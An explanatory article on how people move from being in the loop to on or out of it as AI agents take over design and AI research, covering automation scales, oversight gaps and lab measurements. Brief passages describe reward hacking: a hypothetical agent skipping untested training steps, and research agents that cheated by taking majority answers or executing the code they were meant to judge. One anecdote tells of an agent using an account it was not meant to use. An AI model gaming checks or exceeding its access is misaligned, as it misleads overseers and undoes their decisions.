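# Humans Moving Out of the Loop in AI-Driven Design and Research

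## People in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

AI systems now do much of the work in design and research, including the research that produces new AI systems. People who used to carry out or approve each step increasingly set a goal at the start and look at the result at the end. Engineers and military planners describe such changes by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These phrases are older than today's AI and come from control engineering and aviation. The definitions most people now use came later, from the debate over autonomous weapons.

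### The loop

Design and research are both cycles. Someone chooses a goal, proposes a way to reach it, builds it, tests it, interprets the results and decides what to do next, which is usually to propose something else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (writing the code and collecting the data), running them, and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. The amount of judgement needed varies widely, even within one step. Running an experiment can mean just starting a program, or watching a large training run across many machines and stepping in when something looks wrong.

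*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model, and has to make that program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It works as an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to reach a goal. It rewrites the program, runs it, times it and repeats the loop. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

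Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop. It omits the start and end of the loop, because people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The agent never had to ask whether a faster program was worth having. That part of the work is direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic regards it as the area where people have the advantage for now.

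### What happens if the person does nothing

One question is enough to tell the three arrangements apart: what happens if the person does nothing?

With a human in the loop, an AI agent needs approval before each change takes effect. For example, the agent might propose a different way of loading data in a training program, then wait for an engineer to read the altered lines and approve or reject them. The engineer can stop any change, but work pauses when the engineer is away and otherwise moves only as fast as one person can read.

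With a human on the loop, the agent edits, runs and times the program by itself while the engineer watches a log of changes and speeds and can halt or redirect the run. The engineer sees each change only after it has been made, so by the time they notice a suspicious edit, the agent may have made ten more that depend on it.

With a human out of the loop, the work also goes ahead, but nobody can stop or redirect it in time. For example, an engineer might start the agent in the evening and read in a summary the next morning that the program runs forty times faster and passes every check. An engineer who stays at the desk throughout is out of the loop too if the agent finishes before anyone could have read what it was doing.

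The engineer in this last case can still throw the finished program away, and so is out of the loop for each edit but in the loop for the decision to adopt the result. Research on driving has long dealt with such nested loops. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes an inner loop of steering and braking, which takes milliseconds to seconds, a middle loop of manoeuvres such as lane changes, and an outer loop of choosing the route, which can take hours. A person can leave the inner loops and keep the outer one. Much of the handing over in AI research follows this pattern, so saying that a human "remains in the loop" means little unless we know which loop, and how much happens between one decision and the next.

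The arrangement also affects which faults a person can notice. Suppose the agent gains speed by skipping a part of the training that the correctness checks don't test. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. An engineer who approves each edit is shown the edit that skips the step. An engineer who watches the log may notice it if the entry is clear and comes at a quiet moment. An engineer who reads only the morning summary sees an accurate report of a large speedup and passed checks, but not the skipped step.

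### Where the terms come from

"Loop" is short for control loop. In control theory, a controller moves a system towards a goal by sensing its state, acting on it, sensing the effect and acting again. One of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" that Merat and colleagues found is in a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, for automated aircraft control. The patent describes cases in which a computer would direct the planes and the human controller "could be left out of the loop".

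The idea of a person who supervises a machine instead of operating it took shape in research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways of controlling remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do an unfamiliar job alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. With an experimental system at MIT, an operator could record a routine for removing a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it, pulled, and measured the resistance; if the nut still held, the arm turned it again. The operator, who in later terms was "on the loop", could take back control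 at any moment by moving the control stick or pressing a stop button.

Sheridan and Verplank also set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The boundary between "in" and "on" the loop lies between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out an action if the person approves it. At level six it announces the action in time for the person to prevent it. From level seven upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether the person hears about it afterwards.

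Military planners took up the vocabulary in the 2000s. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), which covered unmanned aircraft, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into the three classes. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input.

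In its report, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, including those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. One example of such limited supervision is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Human Rights Watch cites the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer, who says that the operator has half a second to override the machine and that few operators are willing to challenge what they see as its better judgement. Their reluctance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. The operator formally keeps a veto despite both problems, but a definition of "on the loop" has to include the words "in time" because a veto is useless if the process ends before a person can use it.

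Two days after the report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems is First in the World* (2013) describes it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive uses the term "human-supervised" autonomous weapons for those with a person on the loop.

### Different levels for different steps

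A single level of automation is often too coarse to describe a whole task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the speed-up example, an agent might time every part of the training program and find the slowest one with no human involvement, then offer three possible remedies and wait for the engineer to pick one, then write and test the chosen remedy unattended. The engineer is in the loop only when choosing the remedy, and may have no way of knowing whether the agent offered the right three.

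Levels can also change during the work. The US Air Force plan wanted commanders to set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, likewise says the level for any function can shift over time, either when a person changes it or when the system switches under preset conditions.

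The National Academies record the complaint that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Other critics object that a single line from manual to automatic makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a well-designed tool can increase both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend the scales, arguing that they give a definite meaning to vague words like "semi-autonomous" and let experimenters compare designs. That defence holds for the way the scales are used here, to identify who must act before the next thing happens, but they do not show whether that person understands what is happening.

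### Two senses of "out of the loop"

The phrase "out of the loop" can therefore mean either that a person has no role in the process or that they have a role but have lost track of the process. The two meanings are often confused.

When Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, tried to agree on a definition of "out of the loop", they found that they did not mean the same thing by "the loop". Some papers in their field used the term for drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel, and others for drivers who had stopped paying attention to the road. The group settled on two criteria, physical control and monitoring. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors without controlling is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring requires the driver to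 understand how the situation is about to develop, as well as to watch it. The group also thought of the three states as parts of a continuum.

Human Rights Watch's classes describe how people have set up a system, while the driving definitions describe what a person is doing at a given moment. An engineer with a live log and a working stop button is on the loop by the first standard, but not by the second if they have been answering messages for two hours and could not say what the agent has tried or why. They can stop the agent but have no basis for deciding whether to. Anthropic quotes one of its employees describing days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

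People who supervise automation lose track of what it is doing and take over badly when they have to. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and decades of experiments, many of them with pilots, support it. The National Academies attribute it to failures of vigilance, misplaced trust, systems that give poor feedback about what they are doing, and the lower engagement of people who have less to do. All of these can occur while the person still has authority over the system.

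### Oversight, and how much of it there is

A person in either position is supposed to provide oversight. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research by two conditions: the overseer understands the process, and exercises informed control over it so that it produces the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Either condition can fail while the other holds. An engineer who approves every change without reading it has control but no understanding. If the engineer instead reads the whole log the next day, they may understand the process perfectly, but it is too late to redirect the run.

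Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs, which depends on how much work there is to check, how often the work is wrong and how much harm an error could do. Oversight capacity is how much oversight the available people, expertise and tools could provide. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues use achieved oversight rather than capacity because an organisation with able reviewers can still skip the review to save money or time, or through negligence.

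Suppose agents make 200 changes a week to a company's code, and 50 are important enough that someone should read and understand them. The company's engineers have the capacity to do this for 40, but with a deadline coming they get through only 25, leaving 25 unread. Hiring or better tools could deal with the ten changes that exceed the engineers' capacity. The engineers already had the capacity to read the other fifteen, so adding more would not be enough to get those read.

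Oversight is hard to measure in practice, and people disagree about how much is enough, since it costs money and slows research. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in the demand for oversight, leaving its absolute level open, and propose metrics to track those changes. Automation can narrow or widen the gap. An agent that writes the code frees an engineer to check it, and agents leave records of their work, which people seldom do. But an agent can also produce more code than the engineer can read, and an engineer who no longer writes code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors.

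The demand for human oversight can rise even when the work looks the same. An unnoticed fault in a program that trains a toy model wastes some computing time. If the program trains the company's next model, and that model then takes over improving the program, the fault can pass into the system that does all the later work. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. But the stakes of a single decision grow well before then, as each model does more of the work on the next. An approval that was once a formality can become one of the few chances for a person to catch a mistake.

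## How tasks pass from people to AI systems

People usually hand over a task in pieces, first the typing, then the running and testing, and then the planning. With each piece, they lose knowledge of the work that they used to gain by doing it. Anthropic divides its own history in this way. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, took short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, and then worked with agents that edit files. They now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption", which describes a similar progression for engineering teams in general, in five steps numbered 0 to 4.

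### The stages of delegation

At first, the AI suggests and a person copies. An engineer asks a chatbot for a function, pastes the answer into a text editor and runs it. Because the engineer didn't write the code, they no longer know what the alternatives were or why this one is better. But they still see every line and every error message, because they add all the code to the program and run it themselves. This process keeps a human in the loop without anyone having to design it that way.

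That changes when the agent can edit files and run code. The engineer no longer copies code and error messages back and forth, and so no longer sees most of the failures. If three attempts crash and the fourth passes the tests, the engineer may look only at the fourth, even though the crashes could have shown that the program breaks on unusual input. An engineer who approves each edit is still in the loop, but many people soon stop approving individual edits and read the finished change instead, which puts them on the loop for the edits.

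Next, the agent works for hours and passes parts of the job to other agents, and the person stops working out the method. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally have taken two to three days. An engineer who had spent those days on it would also have learned how the jobs start and which settings they depend on. When agents instruct other agents, the person doesn't see those instructions. If the result is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the original request was unclear or an agent garbled it when passing it on.

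In the last stage, agents review each other's work, routine changes go into the shared code automatically, and a person steps in only when something is flagged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Cherny's description of the top step of his ladder, where "most agents are kicked off by Claude" and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

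The table lists the five steps. Its last column draws on a self-test in Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a developer's commentary on the ladder.

| Step | Agents at work | What the person does | What the person reads before accepting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, gated | None on anything important | The work itself | Everything |
| 1, assisted | One, perhaps two | Makes every decision | Every line |
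| 2, parallel | Five to ten, each in its own copy of the code | Directs the agents and checks in from time to time | Samples of the changes, and test results |
| 3, supervised autonomy | More than ten | Handles exceptions | Samples, or only a notice that the checks passed |
| 4, AI-native | Hundreds to thousands | States what they want | Outcomes |

Managing by exception works only if the system recognises an exception. Rentier Digital describes an agent working on several websites whose owner kept the sites' Google Search Console accounts strictly separate. The owner had never written this rule down because it seemed too obvious. The agent found a more efficient way to do its task through a different account, and a single change undid months of separation. The code worked, so an automatic check had nothing to flag. An engineer at step 1 might have noticed the wrong account in the changed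 lines. Rentier Digital complains that the ladder measures how much an agent can do unsupervised, not whether it understands why the task exists.

Teams hand more work to AI mostly because of their experience with it. If an engineer reads fifty changes and finds nothing wrong, reading the fifty-first feels like a waste of time. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. It compares the handover to a career. A new employee fixes a button that someone else found broken, a more experienced one finds out why the network is slow, and the most senior decide what the team should build next.

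Few organisations give AI the same authority over every task, though. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and car-making. Nearly all of them said a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. But authority varied within each organisation. One company let AI systems write code and review each other's code, but kept the architecture (the overall design of the software) for people. Another used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old software, but people still made the important design decisions. Two of the researchers had earlier published their own five-level scale, and they now think a single scale obscures more than it shows. Cherny's steps are best applied to one kind of task at a time.

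### Why measurable tasks go first

How quickly a task passes from people to AI systems depends largely on how an agent finds out whether it has succeeded. An agent can keep trying and checking its results on its own if a program can score each attempt within minutes, but it has to stop and ask after every attempt if only a person can judge the result. Scores also give people a reason to hand over the task, since they can compare the agent's result with their own.

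Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a very small version of such a system in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a working program that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor. The project has three important files. One holds the data preparation and the scoring code, which nobody is supposed to change. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and only the agent edits it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, and this is the only file the human writes. The agent then repeats a short loop:

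1. Edit the training program to try out an idea.
2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text that it has not trained on.
4. Keep the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise discard it.
5. Record the result and start again.

The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of the unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy chose it because it does not depend on the model's vocabulary, which the agent may change. The fixed training time also keeps comparisons fair when the agent makes the model larger or smaller, because every version gets the same five minutes. But fixing the time means that results from different hardware aren't comparable.

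The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. If a researcher took ten minutes to read each result and choose the next experiment, each cycle would take fifteen minutes, and an eight-hour day would yield 32 experiments, compared with 288 for an agent running around the clock. The researcher's choices would have to be about nine times as productive to make up the difference.

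Karpathy had spent months tuning a training setup by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, an AI agent worked on it for one night and found fine adjustments that Karpathy had missed, some of which affected one another. Karpathy concluded that researchers have to remove themselves as the bottleneck where objective metrics exist, and that people at the major labs trust their own intuition too much. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy making the broader claim that a swarm of agents can take on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a stand-in that takes less compute, such as results from a smaller network. Karpathy thinks the next step is for many agents to explore different paths in parallel, like a research community.

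Karpathy doesn't extend the argument to everything, and says in remarks quoted by The Decoder that models are worse at "anything that feels softer". A change that helps during five minutes of training may also do nothing, or do harm, in a run that lasts weeks, so someone has to decide how far to trust the short test.

### The pressure on what is left

When agents speed up most of a project, the steps that people still do take up a growing share of the time. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Let the original work take one unit of time. Let *f* be the fraction that agents take over and *s* the factor by which they speed it up. The new total is the part that people keep, 1 − *f*, plus the accelerated part, *f*/*s*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

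S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents take over 36 hours of a 40-hour project (f = 0.9) and work ten times faster (s = 10), their part takes 3.6 hours. The person's part still takes four hours, so the whole project takes 7.6 hours and is 5.3 times faster. The person's share of the project time rises from 10% to 53%.

If the organisation wants to go faster still, doubling the agents' speed would save 1.8 hours, while halving the person's four hours would save two. The advantage of cutting human time grows as the agents improve. Even infinitely fast agents would leave four hours of human work, which limits the total speed-up to ten times. The human approval, though a small part of the original forty-hour project, becomes the obvious thing to cut.

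The formula assumes that the person and the agents take turns. In practice, one person can direct several projects, working on one while agents run the others. But at four hours per project, that person can still finish only ten in a forty-hour week, and to finish more they must spend less time on each. The human part may also grow as the agents produce more. Anthropic has found that code review is becoming a bottleneck, and that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

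Cost also favors passing tasks to AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent and $150 an hour for human researchers. The $4 excludes the computers that ran the experiments, but those would cost the same whoever designed the experiments. At these prices, a manager has good reason to save an hour of a researcher's time even if doing so takes thirty agent hours.

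Competition makes it harder for one organisation to keep a slow human step, because rivals that drop it save time. Anthropic makes the related point that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Rules can keep humans involved for a while. An architect of defence surveillance systems told Bosch and colleagues that the law, not the technology, kept humans responsible for lethal decisions, but expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

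### Agents on an open research problem

Karpathy's agent had one file to edit and one number to lower. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested agents on the unsolved problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for the future difficulty of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

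In the main task a model sees two chatbot replies and has to say which one people preferred. A small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) served as the teacher, and one with four billion served as the student. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

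Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and sent their answers to a server that returned the score. After five days and 800 cumulative hours they had recovered 97%, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent hour. The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, and the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

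People still chose the problem, wrote the scoring rubric, built the test sets and tried to remove shortcuts from them. They also gave each agent a vague starting point, such as examining the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In development runs, however, the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps than when they didn't, apparently because the agents rushed into full experiments when a small preliminary test would have been wiser.

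The agents also cheated. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, bypassing the teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and had the further job of catching and disqualifying the entries.

The results only partly carried over to new settings. On new tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made performance in coding worse. The researchers then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the idea badly, since they tried only one simple way of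 eliciting the model's preferences. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on, which a person could not tell from the 97% figure alone.

### Four months later

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Teams of five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about half an hour on one graphics processor per attempt. The score combined three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour, and a method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger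 models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The humans had to submit an idea without testing and revising it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring also favours the agents.

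Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents still benefit from being given a human researcher's idea. In thirty runs, the agents had to implement such an idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In thirty others, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Human starting points had been a large advantage in April, but by August they made no measurable difference. The newer model or the task may explain the change. Every team began by surveying the large published literature on these behaviours, so the agents had plenty of human ideas to draw on even when a researcher didn't provide one.

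The August study also had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Both figures cover only the ten behaviours that the researchers chose to measure. If a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve against, and a person has to notice it first.

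### Will people keep setting the direction?

The people in both studies no longer designed experiments, but they still decided which problems were worth solving and what would count as a solution. Whether people will keep making those decisions is in dispute, and the most direct evidence comes from a test that Anthropic ran on its own researchers' work.

Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken the investigation off course. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

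These were moments at which the human was known to have chosen poorly, so the figures don't mean that the model has better judgement than a researcher. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the human's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win more than half of all decisions only if the human had chosen poorly in over two-thirds of them, which would be a high rate of poor choices for a research team. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because the moments and the method stayed the same.

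One answer is that research judgement will pass to AI systems as other skills have. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and later learned to do it, and they could learn "research taste" in the same way. Taste may also matter less than researchers think. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wen and colleagues add that a crude idea can work better than an elegant one, and they doubt whether an agent needs taste if it can try enough different things. The result with the thirty human ideas fits this view.

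The other answer is that people will keep this part, at least for much longer than the rest. Anthropic allows that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this may require a new idea. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's work from August to October 2026, concluded that AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

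Trying everything also has limits as a substitute for taste. It works when an attempt takes five minutes but fails when one takes weeks on a large cluster, because somebody then has to choose which few to run. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in safety research, where the harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Trying everything also requires a way to score each attempt. Wen and colleagues accept this and expect the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve against without gaming them.

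The two answers are therefore partly about different things. The evidence that agents can choose the next experiment within a given problem is fairly good and improving, but there is much less evidence that they can choose the problem or recognise that a measure has stopped capturing what people wanted from it. Anthropic hopes to narrow that gap by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents on vaguer tasks that have no simple score today, such as scoping a research project.

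Even if people keep choosing the direction, they may have to base that choice on what AI systems tell them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and who barely looks at raw code anymore. To decide that an approach is a dead end, a researcher needs to know how it failed, and in the later stages of delegation that knowledge comes from an agent's account of its own attempts.

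## How much of AI research is now automated

AI companies and outside evaluators have measured the automation of AI research by counting lines of code or hours of agent time, asking researchers how much faster they work, or tracking how quickly the finished models improve. The results are hard to compare because AI can write most of a company's code while people still make nearly all the decisions.

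### A list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to be much use here: one of them, analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and experiments, building code and datasets, running training and other programs, analysing the results, and communicating them.

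Epoch AI gave each task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is sometimes handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI clearly speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
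| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

At ratings 2 and 3, a human is in the loop throughout. At rating 4, the person is usually on the loop during the work and back in the loop to approve the result. Like older scales of automation, the ratings don't show how closely the person pays attention.

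Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It made its list of research tasks because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as benchmark scores, and a rising score on a coding test is weak evidence about the parts of the job that the test leaves out. The list describes research as people do it today, and agents might make progress without some of these tasks, for example if they don't need to write each other memos.

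### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic has applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "leads" (rating 4 in the table) 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that this figure is for August and was below 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, so roughly two-thirds was at rating 3, where people still make the decisions.

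To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 items, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the rating.

The method depends heavily on Claude's judgement of its own role. It also relies on written records, so it could miss decisions that researchers made in conversation. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the models would have moved them all above it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly.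 A longer series would help, as long as changes to the Claude model that does the rating don't shift the results.

### More code, but how much more research?

The best-known figures are about code. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024.

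Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The figure counts lines of code, and an agent may write two hundred lines where a careful engineer would write fifty. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have taken on before. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

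In a July 2026 note for METR, the independent evaluator, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much extra research the extra code could represent. The calculation treats research as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else, and uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

R = M^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output has grown, *β* is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and *R* is the factor by which their total output has grown. If they spent half their time coding, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. If they spent a quarter of their time coding, it gives about 1.7 times as much.

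The formula assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as ideas. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an engineer who used to code for half the week and now gets code instantly could do at most twice as much of the other work. That engineer would then need twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either extra code does substitute for other work to some degree, or a lot of it adds little. Kwa prefers the first explanation and concludes that researchers' output at Anthropic has more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. One reader preferred the second, suggesting that teams now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

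Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Even so, Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Reported gains in speed can overstate gains in the value of people's work. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they have gone without doing it that way. In a review the same month, METR concluded that the answers to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff were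 weak evidence, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own previous research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

An experiment could replace the guesswork by timing developers on some tasks with AI and on others without it. METR tried this and ran into two problems, which it described in a text that appears in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the experiment understates the benefit. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once, which is now an ordinary way to work.

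### Where the agents' time goes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, measured by how long the agents ran. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the people's. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the August figure equals 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, summed across all agents, including those that other agents start. Three agents running in parallel through a working day would account for 24 of those hours.

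Running time measures how much agents are used, so an agent that spends five hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends five hours solving the problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure with the same limitation. In August, Anthropic's interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour its employees worked. The two ratios don't show that Anthropic is more automated than OpenAI, because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and the companies count agents differently.

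OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list to sort what its agents were doing, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That small share is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because a decision about which model to train next may fit on one page, while the code to train it fills thousands.

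One sign of automation is that researchers ask each other for less help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

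### Success rates and interventions

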